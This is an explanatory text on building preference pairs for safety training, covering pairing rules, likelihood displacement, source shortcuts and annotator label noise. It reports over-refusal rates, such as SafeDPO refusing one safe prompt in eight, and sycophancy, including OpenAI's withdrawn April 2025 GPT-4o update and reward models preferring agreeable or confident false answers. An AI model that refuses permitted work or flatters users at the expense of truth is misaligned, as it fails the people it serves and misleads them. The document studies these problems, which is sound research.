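The safe-over-unsafe rule, which the PiKacHHU filter also uses, never marks an unsafe response as chosen. It keeps four of the six pairs and drops B > A, the only pair that teaches the model how to refuse well. In the remaining four, the flat refusal (A) and the helpful refusal (B) are each chosen over C and D, so these pairs give a reward model no evidence that B is better.

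Two safe responses can differ in ways that matter a great deal to the person asking. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a depressed user who asks about ways to end their life. One response cites a policy and declines. Another declines, tells the user that they are not alone, and points to a suicide prevention hotline. A rule that only pairs safe responses with unsafe ones would never compare these two.

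Ranking by safety first and helpfulness second restores B > A, but it also adds C > D, which rewards the full address over the partial one. A developer can drop that pair, or reverse it if the dataset has a separate harmlessness ordering. Using only the best and worst responses in this ranking is also a problem, because it leaves only B > D and removes the response with the full address from the training data.

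### The same rules on a harmless request

Suppose the user asks for the public library's address. A flat refusal scores 1, a refusal that suggests a web search scores 2, the street without the number scores 3, and the full address scores 4. All four responses are safe.

The safe-over-unsafe rule produces no pairs from this prompt. Ranking by safety first produces six, because all the responses tie on safety and are then ranked by helpfulness. In four of the six, the chosen response is an answer and the rejected one is a refusal. A team that applies the safe-over-unsafe rule to a mix of harmful and harmless prompts will discard the harmless prompts that received only safe responses, along with most of the evidence that refusing can be wrong.

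This doesn't always lead to over-refusal, and it didn't in the PiKacHHU models, but a model that hasn't already learned to answer ordinary questions may have to learn this from the preference data.

### Ties, strength and margins

If two responses get the same rating, the developer can drop the pair, pick a winner at random, use a second criterion, or keep the tie with a label of one half. With that label, the loss is lowest when the model being trained gives both responses equal scores, so training on the tie moves their scores closer together.

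Scores also show how far apart two responses are, and many teams keep only pairs that differ enough. Saha and colleagues skip a prompt if its responses all score nearly the same. Otherwise they sort the responses by helpfulness, pair the highest with the lowest and the second highest with the second lowest, and keep pairs that differ by more than 0.1 in helpfulness or in safety.

A minimum score difference should apply to the quality that decided the pair's order. If a developer ranks the address responses by safety first but requires a helpfulness difference of at least 2, the rule discards the comparison of the best refusal (B) with the most dangerous answer (C), because their helpfulness scores differ by only 1.

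Developers can also keep every pair and use the difference as a margin, as Meta did for Llama 2. With $g$ for the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses and $m$ for the margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(g - m),$$

and each pair pushes the scores apart with a force of $\sigma(m - g)$. When the scores are equal, the force is 0.5 without a margin, 0.88 with a margin of 2, and 0.12 with a margin of −2. It is always positive, so a margin changes how hard a pair pushes but never which response it favours.

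This is a limitation of the pairing rule in Saha and colleagues' system, which orders responses by helpfulness and stores their safety scores as margins. On the address request, it would pair C with A and B with D, and the chosen response in the first pair would be the one that gives the address. A margin can weaken how strongly training favours that response, but can't make training favour a refusal instead. Their models still became much safer than their starting versions, perhaps because the most helpful response was often a safe one. The system also generated new attack prompts during training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing rule.

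The best-known conversion of ratings to pairs is for UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. The responses come from four models drawn from a pool of 17. The version most people train on, from Hugging Face, takes the response with the highest overall score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. This keeps one of six possible pairs, and the converted file doesn't show whether the rejected response was the second best or the worst.

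Pairing the best response with a random one may work about as well as pairing it with the worst. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the two methods gave similar results on several tasks. But UltraFeedback's ratings don't include a separate safety label. If its conversion rule were applied to the helpfulness scores in the address example, C would be the chosen response no matter which of the others was drawn as the rejected one.

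### SafeDPO: swap, keep or discard

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a helpfulness ordering. If the chosen response in a pair is unsafe, it either swaps the two responses or discards the pair. The paper compares this with a simpler filter that removes all such pairs.

| Helpfulness ordering | After SafeDPO's rule | After filtering only |
|---|---|---|
| C > B | B > C | Removed |
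| C > A | A > C | Removed |
| D > A | A > D | Removed |
| B > D | B > D | B > D |
| B > A | B > A | B > A |
| C > D | Removed | Removed |

SafeDPO's rule gives the safety-first ranking without the troublesome C > D. The filter leaves only two pairs. The response giving the address was the most helpful, so it won every comparison, and the filter removed every pair that contained it. A model trained on those two pairs gets no direct signal against giving the address. It even learns to avoid the flat refusal, which appears only as a rejected response.

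The experiments fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on XSTest.

| Training | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the helpfulness ordering | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO after filtering only | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on the harmlessness ordering | 81.5% | 4.0% |
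| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful responses but refused one safe prompt in eight. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to their method's strict goal, under which an ideal model gives every unsafe response a probability of zero, whereas Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. The training questions alone can't explain the refusals, because DPO trained on the same dataset's harmlessness ordering refused far fewer safe prompts.

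SafeDPO also adds a margin $\Delta$ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. In theory this leaves the ideal model unchanged, because once the unsafe response has a probability of zero, the gap between the two responses is already larger than any margin. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from SafeDPO's original objective. In practice, most of the safety improvement comes from the swap. SafeDPO was already very safe with $\Delta = 0$, while adding SafeDPO's margin to ordinary DPO did not make it comparably safe, as one would expect if a margin can't change which response training favors. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

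GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods, but five human annotators rated it less helpful than the model before preference training. In their ratings, helpfulness fell from 0.868 to 0.499, while safety rose from 0.43 to 0.943. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's helpfulness ratings partly reflect safety. The annotators' criteria for helpfulness also differed from those in the dataset.

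### Suan: labels for the pairs, not for the loss

Suan, which Cherednichenko and Klypa introduced in September 2026, uses safety labels only to build the pairs. Its loss reads an ordinary prompt with a chosen and a rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

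The first part raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The constant $\tau$, set to 1, has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's margin and weakens this force. The force is 0.27 when the two responses are equally likely and 0.05 when the chosen one is seven times as likely. The second part penalises any change, up or down, in either response's probability relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, it pulls back with a force of at most 0.05. A pair that the model already gets right therefore has little further effect.

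The table averages the results for Cherednichenko and Klypa's eight models on one test of each kind.

| Training | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Answer quality from 1 to 5 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.37 |

Suan kept answer quality and refused far fewer harmless prompts, but attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often as on DPO. This is a good compromise for many uses. SafeDPO's safety figure is hard to interpret because its quality score was low, and a model that answers everything poorly also answers dangerous requests poorly.

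### When the two responses are too similar

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that the lost probability can go to responses that mean the opposite of the chosen one.

Their simplest experiment uses a single prompt containing a statement, and the model answers in one word whether it agrees. The researchers trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained the larger Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell sharply, but that probability shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

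A toy calculation shows how this can happen. A language model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. It scores a possible next token by multiplying that token's vector, number by number, with another vector that represents the text so far, and adding up the results. Say the token vectors have just two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis:

- "No" is (−1, 0).
- "Never" is (−2, 1), a stronger and more emphatic no.
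- "Yes" is (1, 0).

To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1). A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. If "No" starts at 80% and the other two at 10% each, "No" falls to about 52%, "Never" falls to about 1% and "Yes" rises to about 48%. The loss falls a lot, because "No" is now 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. But "Yes" also became more likely, because the subtraction cancelled the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share and left a direction that points towards "Yes".

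For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes while reading the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the same multiply-and-add operation. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell. Counting how much of the text differed between the two responses did not predict the fall, so a developer can't find the risky pairs by looking for similar wording.

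The safety experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt, the researchers sampled two responses from the model and preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. A general reward model broke ties, which were common because both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Although the training's only purpose was to make the models refuse, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

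Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so better tie-breaking would probably not have helped. Refusal rates rose when the researchers filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. They adjusted the score for length because it otherwise tends to flag pairs with a long rejected response. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rates fell again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

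This complicates the case for keeping B > A, since both responses are refusals. Pairs in which both responses refused, or both complied, tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. But many of the refusals in the experiment were probably near-copies, since they came from the same model, while B has an explanation and a lawful alternative that A lacks. Whether that makes B > A safe to train on depends on how the model represents the two responses, so checking the score is worthwhile before adding many such pairs. The safe-over-unsafe rule avoids most of the danger by dropping all such pairs, but it also removes the examples that could teach the model to write a better refusal.

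### When the source gives away the label

Pairs can also be too easy to tell apart. A simple way to build them is to take every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, without comparing the two. Intel's *orca_dpo_pairs* uses GPT-4's responses as chosen and those of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model as rejected. Because the label always matches the source, a model trained on these pairs can lower its loss by learning to imitate GPT-4's style, regardless of what the answer contains.

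Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the way pairs are built affects safety. They built pairs in several ways for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each version. They sent each trained model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged how many responses were fully harmful, and a keyword search counted how many had no stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The table shows results averaged across the six models.

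| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful, by GPT-4o | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's human-chosen response | The trained model's own | 57% | 86% |
| From a larger model of the same family | The trained model's own | 55% | 85% |
| From GPT-4o | The trained model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Best of six small models, by reward model | Worst of the six | 28% | 63% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
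| Best of eleven models, by reward model | Worst of the eleven | 22% | 36% |
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of its own | 14% | 54% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs and that mixing models is harmful. The first conclusion depends on the measure, because by keyword search, responses pooled from eleven models worked better than the model's own outputs for five of the six models and equally well for the sixth. The three worst methods are the same by either measure, and in all three the chosen and rejected responses always come from different sources. The pool also included GPT-4o but did far better, probably because a reward model picked each chosen response and any model could supply either the chosen or the rejected one. The harm therefore seems to come more from the fixed link between source and label than from mixing models.

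The training runs also look like shortcut learning. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, but fell slowly when they came from the model itself. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with hardly any errors. Across all the datasets, models were safest when the classifier did moderately well. Pairs it could barely separate may have differed too little in safety for the model to learn from them.

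Nobody has identified the shortcut. Wang and colleagues started from the version with human-chosen responses, for which 51% of one model's responses were harmful. They matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses (49% harmful), removed formatting marks (60%), and kept only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt (53%). None of these changes made much difference. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly varied between the pairing methods, so a team that checked only those scores would have missed the problem. Counting how often each source supplies the chosen response is a simple precaution.

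### Is it the chosen response or the gap?

Many developers try to make the gap between the two responses as large as possible. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more. In their analysis, if chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_r$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

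If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the two lower terms cancel, leaving $\pi_c$. The trained model then writes responses exactly as good as the chosen ones.

To test this, they scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model and built training sets with different combinations of quality and gap. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation.

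| Held constant | Varied | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A large gap of about 3.5 | Chosen quality, by 2.2 points | From 24.3% to 33.0% |
| A small gap of about 1.4 | Chosen quality, by 3.0 points | From 21.3% to 28.4% |
| The higher-scoring chosen responses | Gap, from 1.9 to 3.5 | From 31.6% to 33.0% |
| The lower-scoring chosen responses | Gap, from 1.3 to 4.5 | From 28.4% to 29.2% |

Each additional point of quality in the chosen response added between 2 and 4 percentage points to the win rate, while each additional point of gap between the chosen and rejected responses added less than 1. Larger gaps may look useful because developers often get them by sampling more responses, which also gives them a better chosen response. Other researchers disagree, and Pan and colleagues cite two studies in which larger gaps helped and two in which moderate gaps worked best.

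The model's own responses also helped here, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but they helped more when the chosen responses were high-quality. Mixing in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen responses, and from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones.

Pan and colleagues tested conversation, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. The rejected response seems to matter much more for safety, which they did not test. Kim and colleagues' filter left only safe chosen responses, yet the model trained on them gave harmless responses to just 26.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. SafeDPO's chosen responses were also all safe, but its swapped pairs added dangerous answers as rejected responses. A refusal shows a model one acceptable way to respond to a request for someone's address, but the model may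 also need to see a rejected response that contains the address to learn not to give it.

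## How reliable are human preference labels?

Every rule for building pairs relies on the ratings and safety labels being correct, but people who judge the same responses often disagree. The usual measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two people give the same label to the same item. With two options, people who chose by coin flip would agree half the time, so a 50% agreement rate is no better than chance.

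The table below compares HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and Safe RLHF with four other collections. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used comparisons between summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *RMB* (2024) is a student-annotated test for reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators.

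| Data | What people judged | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Which reply is better | Anthropic's researchers against crowdworkers | About 63% |
| Summaries | Which summary is better | Labelers against each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Order of several replies | Labelers who made the training data, against each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Order of several replies | A separate group of labelers, against each other | 77.3% |
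| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | Crowdworkers against each other | 81.68% |
| BeaverTails | Which answer is more helpful | Crowdworkers against each other | 62.39% |
| BeaverTails | Which answer is less harmful | Crowdworkers against each other | 60.91% |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness alone | Crowdworkers against each other | 69.00% |
| Safe RLHF | Safety alone | Crowdworkers against each other | 66.53% |
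| Safe RLHF | One overall preference | Crowdworkers against each other | 61.65% |
| RMB | Which response is more helpful | Students against each other | 70% |
| RMB | Which response is less harmful | Students against each other | 86% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Which response is better, and by how much | The three most similar annotations of each pair | Weighted kappa of 0.890 |

Agreement also depends on how much the two responses differ, so these figures don't rank the annotators. In the summary data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. BeaverTails took all its answers from one weak chatbot, so many of its pairs were probably similar. Its harmlessness rankings automatically placed safe answers above unsafe ones, so most of the disagreement about harmlessness presumably comes from pairs in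 which both answers had the same safety label.

The HH-RLHF figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor. Screening labelers doesn't guarantee agreement. OpenAI screened the labelers who made InstructGPT's training data, partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs, but a separate group of labelers who took no such test agreed with each other more often than the screened labelers did.

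Dai and colleagues collected labels for the same responses in two ways, asking annotators either to judge helpfulness and safety separately or to give one overall preference. Agreement was 5 to 7 points higher for the separate judgments. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall preferences. An overall preference requires each annotator to decide how much danger a helpful answer may carry, and annotators differ on this.

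### High agreement after filtering

HelpSteer3-Preference's agreement score of 0.890 is on a different scale because it is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. NVIDIA also calculated it after removing much of the disagreement.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports how this filtering affected an earlier dataset. Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Before filtering, kappa was 0.489. The filtering kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. Kappa rose to 0.843, then to 0.878 when pairs whose average rounded to zero were also dropped.

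The annotators did not change their judgments, and keeping the closest three of five would raise agreement even if they had answered at random. HelpSteer3-Preference selected similar judgments in the same way, so its agreement score of 0.890 applies to the labels it kept and is weak evidence of how often its annotators agreed before that selection.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two people each find it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

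$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

if people are right more often than not. BeaverTails' 61% agreement on harmlessness means that each annotator is right about 73% of the time, and its 82% agreement on safety labels means about 90%. On this reckoning, more than a quarter of individual harmlessness orderings are wrong, compared with a tenth of safety labels.

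The summary data allow a rough check of whether people's errors are independent. If they are, and labelers and researchers are equally accurate, 72% agreement between them implies that each person is right 83% of the time. A majority of three such people would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. In the actual data, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so independent errors are a decent approximation there.

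Elsewhere the assumptions can fail badly:

- **Pairs differ in difficulty.** If half the pairs are obvious and people guess on the other half, they agree 75% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but the true figure is 75%.
- **People make the same mistakes.** Say one pair in ten fools everyone, and people are right 90% of the time on the rest. They agree 84% of the time, and the formula gives 91%, but they are right only 81% of the time.
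- **One rater is better than the other.** If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would put the crowdworkers at 66%. With equal accuracy, both groups would be at about 75%.

And if the question has no right answer, $p$ doesn't measure anything.

### What random flips do to a preference

Label noise means recorded preferences that differ from what the annotator, or the stated standard, would give on careful judgment. The simplest kind is a random flip, such as a wrong click. If a share $q$ of careful judges would prefer a response and labels flip at rate $\epsilon$, the recorded share is

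$$q' = (1-\epsilon)\,q + \epsilon\,(1-q).$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, a response that is truly preferred 90% of the time appears to be preferred only 74% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$). The Bradley–Terry score difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05, less than half its true size.

Clear preferences shrink the most in the data. Even if every careful judge would reject a response, the data show only an 80% preference for the other one, a score difference of 1.39. A pair in which one answer could kill somebody then looks no more decisive than an ordinary pair on which people split four to one.

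If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the same response is still preferred overall, and more labels make that preference easier to detect. When the preference is slight, a 20% flip rate means collecting about 2.8 times as many labels for the same certainty. But flipped labels also make the preference look weaker than it is, and collecting more labels doesn't correct that.

Anthropic saw signs that training a reward model can average out labeling errors. Its largest reward model was trained on crowdworkers' labels, but the model's predictions matched the preferences of Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers' labels did. One would expect this if many of the workers' errors were random and the model had learned the underlying pattern.

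### Experiments with added noise

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

That sounds more robust than it is, because a model that guesses also keeps much of its best accuracy. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF, which kept 78.9% of its best accuracy. If its best accuracy was 70%, a plausible figure for that dataset, it fell to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. HH-RLHF also contains errors to begin with. If a quarter of its labels are already wrong, flipping 30% at random makes 40% wrong. Models trained on UltraFeedback did much better, all keeping at least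 93%.

Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, so it also doesn't show when the gap between the scores shrinks. As Shen and colleagues added noise, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards one half.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how label noise affects the chatbot itself. They sampled pairs of responses from a small language model and labelled them with a large reward model, whose preferences they treated as correct. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels, trained the small model with DPO, and measured how often its new responses beat the old ones according to the same reward model.

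Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Random flips did about as much damage as errors concentrated on close pairs. Neither raising $\beta$, the strength of the pull towards the reference model, nor using dropout, a common guard against memorising the training data, generally helped.

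A dataset with 15% errors and one with 25% may train similar models, while a few more errors can ruin a dataset that is already poor. The experiment can't detect harm from mistakes the large reward model also makes, because that model's answers were treated as correct.

### Training that allows for noise

If a developer knows the flip rate, a corrected loss can undo the flips on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO:

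$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1 - 2\epsilon},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)$ is the loss with the two responses swapped. In the bleach example, the correct record had a loss of 0.31 and the flipped one 1.31. With a 20% flip rate, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Four correct records and one flipped record then average 0.31, exactly the loss on clean data.

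The correction treats every record alike, so it doesn't identify which ones are wrong. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information, so the denominator is zero. The book suggests that rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. BeaverTails' harmlessness orderings would be outside that range, at 27%, if the 73% accuracy calculated above is right.

Newer methods assess each record separately. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. Comparisons that agree with the model's current ranking of the two responses keep a weight of 1. The method lowers the weight of those that strongly contradict that ranking, and at a weight of 0 it treats the label as reversed. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the trained model's win rate didn't fall, and the model beat one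 trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how accurately any algorithm can detect flipped labels. Suppose that 90% of careful judges prefer one response, but a single recorded label favours the other. The label could have been flipped, or it could come from one of the 10%. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even someone who knows the 90% figure will be wrong about whether a label was flipped one time in ten. For a 73% preference, the error rate is 27%, so close comparisons need several annotators.

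*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, which matches labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another over the smallest total distance. A match is close when the texts are similar and the recorded label is near the predicted score. If a response has a "harmful" label but the model scores similar responses as harmless, every match for it is distant. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the data and leaves out the part with the most distant matches. The best share is roughly one minus the noise rate, so the user still needs an estimate of the noise.

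The researchers flipped labels in three training sets and tested on unflipped data. On PKU-SafeRLHF's severity ratings, their method cut the squared error from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, while the best of 15 rival methods reached 0.062. On UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.120 to 0.107, barely ahead of the best rival at 0.108. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with the resulting reward models. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose only from 0.727 to 0.745. Its score on a second safety test rose proportionally more, from 0.217 to 0.268. The method works on ratings of single responses, so someone with only preference pairs can't use it directly.

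Pan and colleagues also estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy, but some of the labels counted as noise may be correct. They ran their software on 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it apparently evaluated each response separately. A terrible response can be the correct choice when the other one is worse, but software that evaluates each response alone will flag its "chosen" label as an error.

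Most of these methods have more trouble when errors follow a pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label is flipped depends on the content of the pair. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested such a case by flipping HH-RLHF labels according to length, so that shorter replies tended to win. Once 20% or more of the labels were flipped this way, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SelectiveRM, which assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, because this assumption fails when the labels have a consistent bias.

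### Errors that don't average out

If people pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, collecting more labels will measure that preference more precisely but won't reduce it. A reward model trained on these labels learns to add 0.41 to the longer answer's score, so a chatbot can raise its score on every prompt by writing more. The bias is hard to detect from agreement rates, because two people who share it would agree on 52% of such pairs, compared with 50% for two people without it.

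*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions research showing that annotators prefer longer responses on average, but adds that individuals differ a great deal. The effect of length is hard to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. The effect of presentation order is easier to deal with, because showing the responses in random order turns it into noise that more data can average out. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because the second was fresher in their minds, or because better models happened to supply it.

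A confident style can mislead reward models too. Bai and colleagues describe a test question about how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply is a fluent account with false details, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). Their reward model scored the false reply much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply, so it was unlike the model-written text used to train the reward model. But because the crowdworkers weren't expected to check facts, their labels also did little to train the model to score polished but false answers lower.

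The bias that researchers have discussed most is a preference for responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found all of them sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth. To see whether human labels could be a cause, they had a language model identify features such as truthfulness, confidence and agreement with the user's views in the responses from about 15,000 of HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these features which response people had chosen. Other features being equal, people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's views.

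In a further experiment, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising responses against a reward model also sometimes made them less truthful. The researchers concluded that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy. That conclusion is fair, since agreement was only one of several influences on the preferences in the data, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

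### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar bias got through both training and testing in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI later withdrew. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it also found that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably made the model's sycophancy worse. The update also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

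The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs ratings and users' choices between two replies, so the model was being tested on winning approval, which it had already learned to do.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because the user results were positive, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27 OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the old version.

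OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down right after reading a reply can report whether it was pleasant, but not whether the advice turned out well. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, add sycophancy tests, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

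### Error or disagreement?

Two careful people can choose different responses without either being wrong. In two datasets with several annotators per pair, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these pairs to identify the causes, and could list several for each pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
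|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

Errors in the responses contributed to at most a quarter of these disagreements. In one safety example, a user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other lists methods, and annotators split over which was better. When annotators disagreed, the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained still favoured one response about as strongly as when annotators agreed.

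Asking the same person twice helps to separate unstable answers from settled views. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found repeated items in a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100. One annotator had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, an annotator gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score of 100 but gave a reworded version 0. When annotators rated two requests with the same meaning, their two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Direct comparisons between two responses may be more consistent than ratings.

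The less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the noise is biased towards permissiveness. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering out these annotators would produce a better reward model.

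The three problems look different when researchers ask more than once and ask more than one person.

| Problem | The same person, asked again | Other people | What more labels do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Often answers differently | Differ without a pattern | Average it out |
| Shared bias | Answers the same way | Tend to make the same mistake | Measure the bias more precisely |
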